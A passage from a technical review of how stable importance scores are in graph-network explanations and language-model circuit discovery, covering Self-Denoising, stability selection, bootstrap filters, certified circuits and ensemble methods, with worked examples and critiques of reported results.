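The hypothesis becomes more useful once it predicts which edges will be unstable at different penalty strengths. Tai and colleagues treat the conciseness penalty as a budget $K$, a limit on the total importance that the model can assign in one graph. In a graph with 20 edges, five of which are needed for the prediction, the scores total 18 if all 20 are positive-signal edges scoring 0.9. The total is 10.5 if the 15 unneeded edges are context-driven and average 0.4, and 5.25 if they are negative-signal edges at 0.05. A tighter penalty should therefore push unneeded edges out of the positive group first. If $K$ falls below 4.5, the model can't keep all five needed edges at 0.9, so some of them should become context-driven too.

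The formal version adds a margin, because the scores of context-driven edges are uncertain. The total stays within the budget with probability at least $q$ if

$$n_p\,\mu_p + n_n\,\mu_n + n_c\,(\mu_c + \delta) \le K, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

where $n$ is the number of edges in a group, $\mu$ is their average score, δ is the margin, and the subscripts stand for the positive-signal, negative-signal and context-driven groups. This guarantee is quite loose. At $q = 0.8$, the margin alone comes to 1 for every context-driven edge, and no edge can score more than 1. At that level or above, moving an edge from the positive group to the context-driven group never reduces the budget that the formula requires, which is the opposite of what the argument needs. The argument is more convincing when it rests on the averages, as in the 20-edge example.

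To test the idea, Tai and colleagues compared how much each edge's score moved with how much the scores of its neighbouring edges moved:

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \big|m^{(1)}_{ij} - m^{(2)}_{ij}\big|, \qquad \Delta c_{ij} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{uv} \Delta s_{uv}$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the scores from the two passes, and the sum runs over the $k$ edges next to edge $ij$. If context drives an edge's score, $\Delta s$ and $\Delta c$ should rise and fall together. SMGNN was trained on BA-2MOTIFS with several values of β, and Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between $\Delta s$ and $\Delta c$ were calculated separately for important and unimportant edges.

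At small β, important edges largely kept their scores, and the correlation was higher among unimportant edges. As β increased, the correlation among important edges rose, with a large jump at β = 0.5, and at β = 1 it could exceed the correlation among unimportant edges. Accuracy stayed between about 95% and 97% under weaker penalties, then fell to roughly 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1.

The budget argument predicts this pattern, which limits how unstable scores can be used. Under a moderate penalty, an unstable score suggests that the edge doesn't matter. Under a severe penalty, the edges that matter become unstable too, so a method that marks down unstable edges would start to remove them from the explanation. The fall in accuracy gives at least some warning of this.

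$\Delta c$ is an indirect measure of context, though. The messages weaken between the passes because edge weights go from 1 to $m^{(1)}$, whereas $\Delta c$ measures how far the neighbours' scores move from $m^{(1)}$ to $m^{(2)}$. A neighbour that scores 0.1 both times adds nothing to $\Delta c$, even though its message has lost 90% of its strength. The test establishes that the scores of adjacent edges tend to move together. That fits the context account, but adjacent edges share a node, so anything that shifts that node's embedding would tend to move their scores together. Correlating $\Delta s$ with the average of $1 - m^{(1)}$ over the neighbours would have been a more direct test.

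Tai and colleagues also note that the correlation among unimportant edges is only moderate. They take this as evidence for negative signals, since edges with stable low scores would weaken the correlation. They may be right, but a rough measure of context would weaken it too. The test covers only one model design and one synthetic dataset.

### Self-Denoising

The correction built on this account, Self-Denoising, takes one extra forward pass and no training. It runs re-explanation once, measures how far each score moved, and lowers the first score in proportion:

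$$\tilde{m}_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \big(1 - \eta\,\Delta s_{ij}\big)\, m^{(1)}_{ij}\Big)$$

The number η sets the strength of the correction. At η = 0, the explanation doesn't change. At η = 1, an edge whose score moved by 0.4 loses 40% of its first score. Since no score can move by more than 1, the floor at zero has an effect only when η is above 1.

Suppose an edge that the prediction needs scores 0.80 on the first pass and 0.78 on the second. A spurious edge, whose high score overstates how much the output depends on it, scores 0.85 and then 0.45. The original explanation ranks the spurious edge higher. Tai and colleagues show that, if the spurious edge is also the less stable one, Self-Denoising puts the pair in the right order whenever

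$$\eta > \frac{m^- - m^+}{m^-\Delta s^- - m^+\Delta s^+}$$

where the plus signs mark the needed edge and the minus signs the spurious one. In this example the threshold is 0.05 / (0.340 − 0.016), or about 0.154. At η = 0.5, the needed edge keeps a score of 0.792 and the spurious edge drops to 0.68.

The same setting can also put a correct ranking in the wrong order. Suppose the needed edge scores 0.80 and then 0.50, perhaps because it lost support from its neighbours, while the spurious edge scores 0.70 both times. The first explanation ranks them correctly. At η = 0.5, the needed edge falls to 0.68, below the spurious edge. Any η above about 0.417 produces this error. The formula contains no information about which edge the prediction needs, so its reliability depends on the assumption that needed edges are more stable.

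Self-Denoising also lowers an edge's score whether the second pass raised or reduced it. An edge that scores 0.3 in the first pass and 0.7 in the second ends up at 0.18 when η = 1. If the first pass inflated some scores because of their surroundings, it may well have depressed others, and Self-Denoising can't raise those. It can only move such an edge up the ranking by lowering the scores of the edges around it.

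A more basic concern is that the corrected mask no longer shows the weights the model used in its original prediction. People often trust SI-GNNs because the mask is part of the computation, so an edge that scored 0.85 entered the prediction with a weight of 0.85. After Self-Denoising, the explanation lists that edge at 0.68. Tai and colleagues run the prediction again from the corrected graph when they measure accuracy, but the new prediction and its explanation then come from a slightly different procedure.

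### How strong the correction should be

A larger η corrects more of the rankings in which the spurious edge is the unstable one, but it also takes the weighted graph further from anything the model saw in training. Tai and colleagues derive a limit. To keep the change in the prediction below ε, it is enough that

$$\eta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\nabla f(M^{(1)})\|_\infty \sum_{(i,j)} m^{(1)}_{ij}\,\Delta s_{ij}}$$

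where the gradient term is the largest effect that a small change in any single edge weight has on the prediction. The sum, multiplied by η, is the total score that the correction removes. The derivation uses a linear approximation, so one should trust it only for small corrections.

The sum runs over all edges, so the same η can disturb a large graph more than a small one. If a molecule has 30 bonds and each bond's score of 0.5 changes by 0.1, the sum is 1.5. Tai and colleagues also prove a version for binary classifiers that sample edges at random, in which the expected prediction shifts by at most η times the sum. At η = 1, the bound for this molecule would be 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't shift by more than 1. Neither result gives a practical value for η.

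They choose η by validation accuracy, because a corrected explanation that still contains the relevant evidence should still lead to the right label. But accuracy can also drop because the corrected graphs differ from those the classifier was trained on. They therefore freeze the explainer and the encoder and fine-tune the classifier on corrected explanations for 10 epochs before comparing values of η. After this fine-tuning, accuracy rises over a moderate range of η and falls when η becomes too large. They also report that η = 0.5 or η = 1 works well in most settings without any search. However, η = 0.5 produced the wrong order in the example above, so a default that works well on average can still damage an individual explanation.

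The full procedure requires a little training for the adaptation. Because the explainer is frozen, this doesn't change the edge scores, so anyone who only wants a better ranking of the edges can skip the adaptation and use a default η.

### What the correction improves

With the GIN encoder, Tai and colleagues applied Self-Denoising to the ten trained models of each design on all four datasets. It raised the average AUC in all 16 combinations of design and dataset. Each cell of the table gives the average AUC, in per cent, for the original model, the same model with Self-Denoising, and the model after self-consistency training with no extra penalty, in that order.

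| Model | BA-2MOTIFS | 3MR | BENZENE | MUTAGENICITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 99.31 / 99.47 / 99.14 | 97.25 / 98.68 / 97.66 | 83.51 / 87.39 / 85.13 | 91.71 / 93.14 / 81.79 |
| CAL | 98.64 / 98.71 / 98.80 | 96.25 / 97.74 / 97.23 | 77.64 / 79.12 / 88.74 | 96.39 / 96.88 / 96.52 |
| SMGNN | 99.32 / 99.47 / 99.87 | 97.00 / 98.59 / 98.39 | 84.38 / 88.05 / 90.07 | 98.12 / 98.51 / 98.30 |
| GSAT | 99.30 / 99.44 / 99.30 | 98.38 / 99.22 / 98.91 | 90.66 / 92.17 / 92.80 | 99.01 / 99.11 / 99.38 |

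The largest gain is 3.9 points, for GAT on BENZENE. On BA-2MOTIFS no design gains as much as 0.2 points, because there was almost nothing left to improve. The correction adds only 4–6% to the running time and uses no labels to compute the new scores. The regularity of the gains is more impressive than their size, and it supports the method's assumption that important edges are more stable than unimportant ones, at least on these benchmarks. If both kinds were equally unstable, marking down unstable edges should have lowered the AUC about as often as it raised it.

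Self-Denoising also makes the explanations more concise. For example, SMGNN's average edge score on BENZENE falls from 46.73% to 38.46%. Tai and colleagues point out that this drop is not evidence of quality by itself, because Self-Denoising can only lower scores. Their plots of the score distributions are more relevant, because they show that unimportant edges account for most of the decrease while important edges keep roughly the same scores.

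Accuracy changes little when the model predicts from corrected explanations without adaptation. In a typical case, SMGNN on MUTAGENICITY goes from 89.53% to 89.19%. With an adapted classifier, accuracy rises by up to 8 points, though GSAT on BA-2MOTIFS was already at 100%. The correction may not account for all of these gains. The biggest is for CAL on BA-2MOTIFS, from 91.90% to 99.80%, where the original accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 12 points across seeds. A few of the ten models must have been doing badly, and ten more epochs of tuning might have fixed them without the correction. The main comparison doesn't include models given the same extra tuning on their *uncorrected* explanations.

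The results for faithfulness are mixed. FID− improves from 2.07% to 1.12% for SMGNN on BENZENE and worsens from 0.37% to 1.22% for GAT on MUTAGENICITY. The GAT result isn't very worrying because the original explanation kept nearly the whole graph.

Tai and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other encoders, GraphSAGE and GatedGCN, which combine the messages from neighbouring nodes in different ways. AUC still rises in most cases, though by less. On BENZENE the gains range from 0.3 to 1.5 points. For GSAT on BA-2MOTIFS, AUC falls from 99.10 to 99.06 with GraphSAGE and from 98.49 to 98.47 with GatedGCN, but these losses are far too small to matter.

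CAL's faithfulness suffers much more. Its FID− on BENZENE rises from 6.23% to 14.81% with GraphSAGE and from 5.84% to 12.29% with GatedGCN. Tai and colleagues say this happens because CAL predicts from the full graph, so lowering edge scores makes its input less familiar without necessarily removing evidence it relied on. They add that adapting the classifier eases the problem. In the two BENZENE cases, adaptation lowers FID− only to 10.27% and 10.45%. On MUTAGENICITY with GraphSAGE, FID− rises from 2.03% to 5.95% after the correction and then to 10.88% after the adaptation. An unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation if training the classifier on such inputs makes the result worse.

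### Combining the correction with an ensemble

Tai and colleagues combined Self-Denoising with Explanation Ensemble by correcting each model's explanation before averaging over five models, and they report better results than from averaging alone. This suggests that the edges that move under re-explanation are not exactly the ones that differ between seeds, since using both methods would otherwise add nothing. For GAT with a GatedGCN encoder on BA-2MOTIFS, single models with Self-Denoising average an AUC of 99.14, an ensemble without it reaches 99.53, and the combination reaches 99.64.

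The differences are small, and the combination isn't better on every measure. With GraphSAGE on the same dataset, GAT's accuracy is 99.90% for the ensemble alone and 99.88% with Self-Denoising added. Still, the two kinds of instability seem to overlap only partly, which makes sense given how they arise. Each model may give a high, perfectly stable score to a different arbitrary edge, which a comparison between seeds would reveal but re-explanation wouldn't. If an edge's surroundings inflate its score in the same way in every model, the average stays high, and only re-explanation might reveal the problem.

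### Correcting the scores or training the model

Tai and colleagues write that self-consistency training often gives better explanations than Self-Denoising, as they expect, because training can adjust the model itself. The table gives this claim mixed support. When each design keeps its original penalty, Self-Denoising has the higher AUC in 10 of the 16 cells. Training does better once the researchers add a conciseness penalty to the designs that need one. With the penalty added to CAL, and GAT left out because its results then duplicate SMGNN's, training has the higher AUC in 7 of 12 comparisons.

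On BENZENE, training beats Self-Denoising in all three of those designs, by more than 10 points for CAL, but on 3MR Self-Denoising is slightly ahead in all three. Training probably has the advantage when the original scores contain many stable errors, because it can raise or lower any score, while Self-Denoising leaves stable errors unchanged. Training also produces lower FID− in most cases, as expected from its loss.

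The strongest argument for leaving the model unchanged comes from GAT on MUTAGENICITY. After self-consistency training without an added penalty, GAT scores practically every bond 1, with an average edge score of 99.99%. Its FID− is zero and its accuracy is high, at 93.65%, but its AUC has fallen by ten points to 81.79, and the spread between seeds is over 12 points. Self-Denoising can't cause this kind of collapse because it never raises a score. On the same models without self-consistency training, it lowers the average score from 88.66% to 74.17% and raises the AUC to 93.14.

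A retrained SI-GNN still predicts from the mask it reports, which is no longer true after Self-Denoising. That is a good reason to prefer training for someone who is about to deploy a new model and can check it for collapse. Someone explaining a model already in use can't retrain it without changing what they are meant to explain, so the correction is the better option for them. Applying both to the same model would achieve little, because after successful training the scores hardly change between the two masks, and Self-Denoising relies entirely on those changes.

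## Keeping only the edges that recur

Self-Denoising uses the single extra round of scores that re-explanation gives for a graph network. People who look for circuits in language models can usually run many more rounds, because they can redraw the prompts as often as they like. A natural way to combine the rounds is to count how often each edge is selected, for example keeping an edge selected in 95 of 100 rounds and dropping one selected in 40. Statisticians studied this kind of filter long before it was applied to circuits, and under certain assumptions they can limit how many wrong edges it lets through.

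### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the filter in *Stability Selection* (2008) for problems with far more candidate variables than observations. In one of their examples, the task is to find which of 4,088 genes affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium makes, using expression levels from 115 samples. A common tool for this is the Lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The Lasso selects the variables with non-zero coefficients, but the selection depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, and there is no reliable way to choose that strength.

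Their method wraps around the Lasso or any other selection procedure:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the procedure on that half and record which variables it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and compute each variable's inclusion frequency.
4. Keep the variables whose frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

To test this, they shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which broke the shuffled genes' link to the vitamin. A Lasso with the penalty that predicted best in cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they plotted inclusion frequencies instead, at least four of the six intact genes were clearly separated from the rest.

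They also used the method to select edges in a network of 160 of the genes, which has 12,720 possible edges. The network links two genes if their expression levels remain related after accounting for all the others. They then shuffled each gene's expression levels separately, so that the correct network had no edges. Stability selection returned very few edges or none, while the same estimator without it did much worse.

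### A limit on false selections

Let $p$ be the number of candidates, $q$ the average number that the procedure selects per round, and $V$ the number of noise variables (those with no real effect) that pass the threshold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

For GPT-2 small, $p$ is 32,491 edges. If each round selects 400 of them, about 1.2% of the total, and the threshold is 0.9, the limit is

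$$\frac{1}{0.8}\cdot\frac{400^2}{32{,}491} \approx 6.2$$

so one should expect at most about six false edges in the final circuit.

The proof assumes that the procedure is no worse than guessing and treats all noise edges alike. A given noise edge then has at most a 400 in 32,491 chance, or 1.2%, of being selected in any one round. If the data is split into two halves that share no prompts, the halves are independent, so the chance that the edge is selected in both is at most 1.2% squared, or about 0.015%. An edge with an inclusion frequency of at least 0.9 must be selected in both halves in at least 80% of such splits, because each half can miss it at most 10% of the time. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a noise edge meets this requirement is at most 0.015% divided by 0.8. Summing over all 32,491 edges gives an expected total of at most 6.2 such noise edges.

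Either lowering the threshold to 0.6 or doubling the selection to 800 edges per round raises the limit to 24.6. At a threshold of 0.9, limiting the expected number of false edges to one would mean selecting only about 161 edges per round. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the selected variables hardly depended on the threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, even though the limit changes fourfold over that range. The limit applies to an *expected* number, which can exceed one, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out. It does not give the probability that any particular edge is false.

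### Why circuits may break the assumptions

The assumption that all noise edges are alike is doubtful for circuits. Formally, the noise variables must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint distribution of the selections. Edges in a trained network are unlikely to meet this requirement. EAP scores grow with the change in activation, so an edge leaving a component whose activations differ a lot between the clean and corrupted prompts tends to score higher, whether or not the edge matters. If 50 unimportant edges score high on every prompt for this reason, all 50 will pass any threshold, and the limit of 6.2 will be far too low.

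Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example of such an error in regression. An irrelevant variable correlates with two relevant ones, and once the correlation exceeds 0.5, the Lasso always selects the irrelevant variable too. More samples don't help, because every sample leads to the same mistake. So they varied the method as well as the data, giving each variable a randomly chosen penalty in each round. The irrelevant variable was then selected much less often.

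They concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would like. When they tested their limit on false selections with two real sets of predictors that probably violate the assumption, the number of false selections still stayed close to the intended level. That is reassuring for regression, but they had generated the responses themselves, so they knew which variables had a coefficient of exactly zero. In a neural network, patching almost any edge changes the output a little, so there may be no edges with exactly zero effect to count as false selections.

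Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, avoid the problem by not distinguishing signal from noise. Their variant always uses both halves of each split, and it limits how many of the selected variables are ones the underlying procedure *rarely selects*. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), this removes the need to assume exchangeability or that the procedure is no worse than guessing. The limit therefore suits circuits better, but it is a weaker guarantee. It restricts how many edges are selected by chance, but doesn't count an edge as an error if the procedure consistently selects it for a bad reason.

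Circuit researchers tend to use bootstrapping, which is a further departure because the proof relies on two halves with no data in common, and bootstrap samples overlap. Meinshausen and Bühlmann expect the two kinds of resampling to behave similarly, and an earlier method called Bolasso does much the same thing with bootstrap samples and a threshold of 1. Still, the figure of 6.2 applies to half-samples.

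A frequency filter can also remove edges that belong in the circuit. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the procedure picks each one in half of the rounds. Both have a frequency of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.9 removes them, although the information reaches the output in every round. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting how often a procedure selects *at least one* member of a group instead. This requires knowing the groups in advance, and it wouldn't find a backup edge that shows no effect until another edge is removed.

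### Filtering edges by the sign of their scores

In 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ran a shared task in which teams tried to find more faithful circuits than the benchmark's existing methods had found. Nikankin and colleagues found that some edges' scores change sign between samples of the same task, which may mean that those scores are noisy. This finding motivated the filter they entered.

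Their filter doesn't count selections. It computes EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap samples and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each edge's ten scores. It then forms the interval

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}$$

and keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold, on the positive or the negative side depending on the sign of μ. The surviving edges keep μ as their score, and a separate algorithm assembles a connected circuit from them.

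This test is more lenient than the usual 95% interval. The spread of the bootstrap averages, σ, estimates how much an edge's average would vary between datasets. Dividing σ by √10 gives how precisely ten resamples estimate the average of the existing dataset. With a threshold of zero, an edge would pass once its mean exceeded about 0.6σ, whereas an ordinary test would require about 2σ. Roughly half of the edges with no real effect would pass. A higher threshold makes the filter stricter, but drawing more bootstrap samples makes it more lenient, which is the opposite of what one would want.

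The filter still changes the circuits a good deal. The table compares the standard greedy algorithm with and without the filter on the benchmark's validation sets. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. IOI (indirect object identification) is the task of working out which of two people receives something, and ARC is a set of easy science questions.

| Model and task | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.93 → 3.19 | 0.041 → 0.097 |
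| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 → 2.62 | 0.025 → 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 → 5.61 | 0.056 → 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 → 1.25 | 0.140 → 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 → 1.91 | 0.123 → 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 1.92 → 1.98 | 0.042 → 0.049 |

On its own, the filter improves CPR in all six settings, by between 1% and 16%, but worsens CMD in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, CMD becomes eleven times as large. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperform the full model on average, so a rise from 2.93 to 3.19 makes the circuit better at the task but no more like GPT-2. CMD probably matters more when the circuit is meant to explain the model. CMD may get worse because some edges help on certain prompts and hurt on others. The filter removes these edges because their average sign is unstable, but the full model still uses them, so a circuit without them behaves differently.

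Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and used the filter only in their entry for CPR. They combined it with integer linear programming, an optimisation method, to look for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. On the public test sets, the combination beat the baseline in four of the six settings. The number of bootstrap samples made no consistent difference, although for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice the CPR fell from 1.39 with five samples to 1.08 with fifteen, worse than with no filter.

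### Counting across pruning settings

Analysing a circuit also requires choosing a cut-off, and a different cut-off could give a different circuit from the same scores. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) therefore keeps the scores fixed and varies the cut-offs. Each graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt. Its nodes are features, the more interpretable units of a substitute component that imitates part of the model, and its edges are the direct effects of one node on another. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that account for a chosen share of the total influence on the output, such as 80% for nodes and 98% for edges.

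An edge's stability score is the share of settings in which it survives. The edges that survive in every setting form the consensus circuit. Parekh treats edges with moderate stability and high influence as possible alternative pathways, and rejects edges with low stability and low influence. Unlike the threshold in classic stability selection, Parekh's does not come from a formal limit on errors. Parekh states that the score measures agreement between analysts' choices, not causal correctness.

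The main measure of quality is influence retained, the share of the graph's total influence on the output that still gets through when only the chosen edges remain. A representative run with three settings gave these results:

| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0.6 (nodes) and 0.95 (edges) | 625 | 0.78 |
| Thresholds 0.8 and 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Thresholds 0.9 and 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |
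| Union of all three | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Consensus of all three | 625 | 0.78 |
| Union, cut to the 625 most influential edges | 625 | 0.73 |

Parekh emphasises that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union and retains most of the influence, but in this run the tightest setting alone would have produced the same graph. The consensus has exactly as many edges as the smallest of the three graphs, and the union has exactly as many as the largest. The graphs are nested, so any edge that survives the tightest setting also survives the other two. A larger experiment with 25 settings probably has the same problem, since 0.6 and 0.95 are again the lowest thresholds in the grid.

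This also weakens several of the supporting results. Parekh checks that the consensus retains at least as much influence as the worst single setting. It does on all 20 prompts, but this is almost guaranteed if the consensus is identical to one of those settings. Edges that appear in all three graphs have about 70 times the average influence of edges that appear in only one, as expected when pruning keeps edges by influence. The consensus beats the trimmed union, 0.78 to 0.73, but that comparison is between two ways of cutting a graph down to 625 edges and doesn't involve recurrence.

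The activation patching test is more independent of the pruning. Parekh blanks out a random half of the model's internal states, each of which belongs to one layer and one position in the text. Restoring the states that correspond to consensus nodes recovers more of the correct answer's score than restoring the same number of matched states from elsewhere ($p = 0.0004$). This is good evidence that the consensus contains important parts of the model, but it can't show that they are important because they recur, since the most influential nodes are also the ones that survive every setting.

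Counting how often an edge recurs across settings would be more informative if each setting could keep edges that another drops, for example by using different estimators or different substitute components. Parekh's framework allows different substitute components, and varying them would be closer to the random penalties that Meinshausen and Bühlmann used to expose a variable that the Lasso always selected.

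### Certifying that a selection won't change

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) return to resampling the data and aim for a guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run an existing circuit discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. The method can select edges, as EAP-IG does in their tests on GPT-2, or nodes, which in their image classifiers are feature channels. If a component's inclusion frequency is reliably above a threshold τ, they certify it as part of the circuit. If it is reliably below 1 − τ, they certify it as outside the circuit. Otherwise, the procedure abstains, and the component is left out of the circuit without a certificate.

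The certificate covers changes to the dataset. An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one example, and the guarantee holds for any combination of up to $r$ edits, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For images, τ is 0.95 and $p_{\text{del}}$ is 0.6, which gives $r = 1$. Replacing one photograph affects only the rounds in which that photograph survives deletion, or 40% of them. The inclusion frequency can fall by at most 0.4, so a channel that started above 0.95 is still above 0.55, and a majority of rounds still select it. With $r$ edits the largest possible fall is $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the formula gives the largest $r$ for which a majority of rounds is still certain to select the channel.

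Anani and colleagues prove that the edits can't turn a certified "in" into a majority for "out". This is slightly weaker than their description of the result as a circuit that provably doesn't change. A channel whose frequency falls from 0.96 to 0.56 keeps its majority but no longer clears the threshold of 0.95, so a fresh run of the procedure would abstain and leave it out. The certificate also doesn't show whether the component matters to the model.

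Larger values of $r$ require more deletion, which requires a large dataset. On two of the three language tasks, the researchers report certificates for 42 to 59 edits with $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$ and only 100 prompts. At that setting, a round keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of rounds keep none. An edge selected in every non-empty round but no empty ones would have a frequency of only 0.63, below every threshold they tried. These certificates must therefore depend on what the procedure returns for an empty sample. For images, large values of $r$ hurt accuracy with 50 photographs per class but not with 1,000.

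The circuits score well on Anani and colleagues' measures. Circuit accuracy is the share of correct answers when only the circuit is active, and the table shows it at the circuit size where it is highest. IOI-Hard uses longer prompts than IOI, and in Greater-Than the model has to supply the year that completes a span.

| Model and test | Circuit accuracy, base method → certified | Components kept, base method → certified |
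|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 83% → 95% | 70% → 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 60% → 94% | 40% → 34% |
| GPT-2, IOI | 100% → 100% | 30% → 13% |
| GPT-2, IOI-Hard | 100% → 100% | 20% → 12.5% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 100% → 100% | 4% → 1% |
| GPT-2, IOI-Hard with added distractors | 85% → 91% | 30% → 30% |

On the language tasks, certification mostly removes edges that the circuit doesn't need. For Greater-Than, it reduces the circuit from about 1,300 edges to about 325. The comparison somewhat favours certification, because the researchers tried several values of τ and $p_{\text{del}}$ for each task and report the best.

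The accuracy gains on images are harder to interpret. ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, and the full ResNet-101 gets only 7% of them right, so a circuit that gets 94% right is not reproducing what the model does. The researchers test the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. Removing channels that support other classes could therefore raise this accuracy without making the circuit a better account of how the model recognises images. The gain on ordinary ImageNet also depends on how channels are scored, shrinking from 12 points to one or two with two other scoring methods. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, peak accuracy barely changes.

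Certification takes little compute because a channel's score on an image doesn't depend on which other images are in the sample, so the researchers compute every score once and reuse it. For one ImageNet class, 1,000 rounds took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single ordinary run.

### Combining different methods

Researchers can also look for agreement between estimators, much as Explanation Ensemble averages over separately trained models. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG for the same shared task that Nikankin and colleagues entered. Averaging an edge's three scores worked better than taking the lowest, which is high only if every method scores the edge highly, or the highest, which needs only one method to do so.

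Even averaging helped little when the methods were similar. Over three combinations of model and task on the private test set, mean CPR was 1.59 for both the ensemble and the best single method, and the ensemble's mean CMD was slightly worse. Adding a fourth method, edge pruning, raised CPR to 1.83 and brought CMD back to the baseline's 0.03. Edge pruning learns a mask by gradient descent, which Mondorf and colleagues started from the EAP-IG scores. Edge pruning alone reached a CPR of 1.75, so most of the improvement seems to come from using a better method and a smaller part from combining several.

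### Stable by construction

Anani and colleagues ran their full procedure 40 times with different random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet classes. The resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.973, and even among the ten least stable classes no pair fell below 0.95. Only the random deletions changed between runs, while the model and photographs stayed the same. With 1,000 rounds per run, each channel's frequency is almost the same every time, so only channels close to the threshold can enter or leave the circuit. The high overlap therefore indicates that 1,000 rounds are enough to make the circuits stable across seeds. It isn't comparable with the 56% that Méloux and colleagues found, because their data changed between rounds.

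The same objection applies to any method that selects by frequency, because discarding whatever varies leaves a stable remainder whether or not that remainder is right. Anani and colleagues agree that the remainder will be stable, writing that "certification is stable by construction". They consider this an advantage, because noise that would flip a borderline channel in an ordinary run leads to an abstention instead. They also support their case with more than the seed result.

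One of their replies is to find the circuits again on different data, comparing the circuit for each ImageNet class with the circuit for the same class on photographs with unusual backgrounds, poses or image quality. These datasets differ by far more than the one edit the certificate covers, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the circuits agree. The certified circuits still had a higher median overlap than the uncertified ones, except on ImageNet-O, where both varied widely. This result is more convincing because certified circuits are never larger than uncertified ones at the same setting, and smaller selections overlap less by chance.

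They also reply with a comparison to majority voting, which uses the same 1,000 rounds but keeps every channel that appears in more than half of them. Any difference must therefore come from certification's stricter threshold. Voting improved circuit accuracy over a single run, and certification improved it much further on all five image datasets. Certification drops the channels with split votes, and in the examples the researchers visualised, many of these respond to things that merely accompany the object, such as the hands and wrists in pictures of digital watches.

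The comparison shows that a strict threshold has effects that averaging alone doesn't. Whether they are an improvement is judged by circuit accuracy, which is higher when a circuit favours its own class. A fairer test would run the same circuits on images of other classes and check whether they reproduce the full model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

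## Why importance can rightly change between rounds

A removal score measures the effect of deleting one edge while everything else stays in place, so the score may rightly change if something else is removed too. Self-consistency training, Self-Denoising and frequency filters nevertheless all treat a changed score as a fault, whether in the model, the explanation or the edge.

### Two edges and one output

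Suppose a model outputs 1, and an edge's importance score is how much removing that edge alone lowers the output. Let edges A and B be substitutes, meaning that either is enough to produce the 1. Removing A leaves B, so the output stays at 1 and A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Once A is gone, though, removing B lowers the output from 1 to 0, so B scores 1.

Now suppose the model needs both A and B. Removing either one takes the output to 0, so both score 1. Once A is gone, the output is already 0, so removing B changes nothing and B scores 0.

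| Relation | A at first | B at first | B once A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (either suffices) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partners (both needed) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All of these scores are correct and free of noise, so a rule that rewards unchanged scores is wrong about B in both rows. Lowering B's score because it changed is also wrong. With η = 1, the Self-Denoising formula would cut B's score from 1 to 0 if B is a partner and leave it at 0 if B is a substitute, so B would drop out of the explanation in both cases.

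Tai and colleagues apply that formula to re-explanation, which weakens each edge according to its own score. Two partners that both score 1 would enter the second pass at full weight and keep their scores. But two substitutes that both score 0 would be removed from the second input, and the output would fail. However, an SI-GNN learns its scores instead of measuring them by removal, so it may well give both substitutes a high score.

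One could also average over the order of removal. Removing B causes a drop of 0 or 1, depending on whether A was removed first, so the average drop is 0.5, and the same holds for A. This average doesn't depend on the order, but it is 0.5 for both substitutes and partners, so it no longer shows whether the model can do without one of them.

Something like the top row occurs in a real network. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed three edges from GPT-2, one at a time and in pairs, and tested it on the IOI task. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Each edge's importance is therefore almost zero at first, but about 68 percentage points once one of the others has been removed.

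The result is a little puzzling because the three edges lie end to end on a single path from the input to the output, so cutting one of them should do as much damage as cutting two. The edges must interact in some way the path doesn't capture, but their scores clearly depend on one another.

### Compensation in language models

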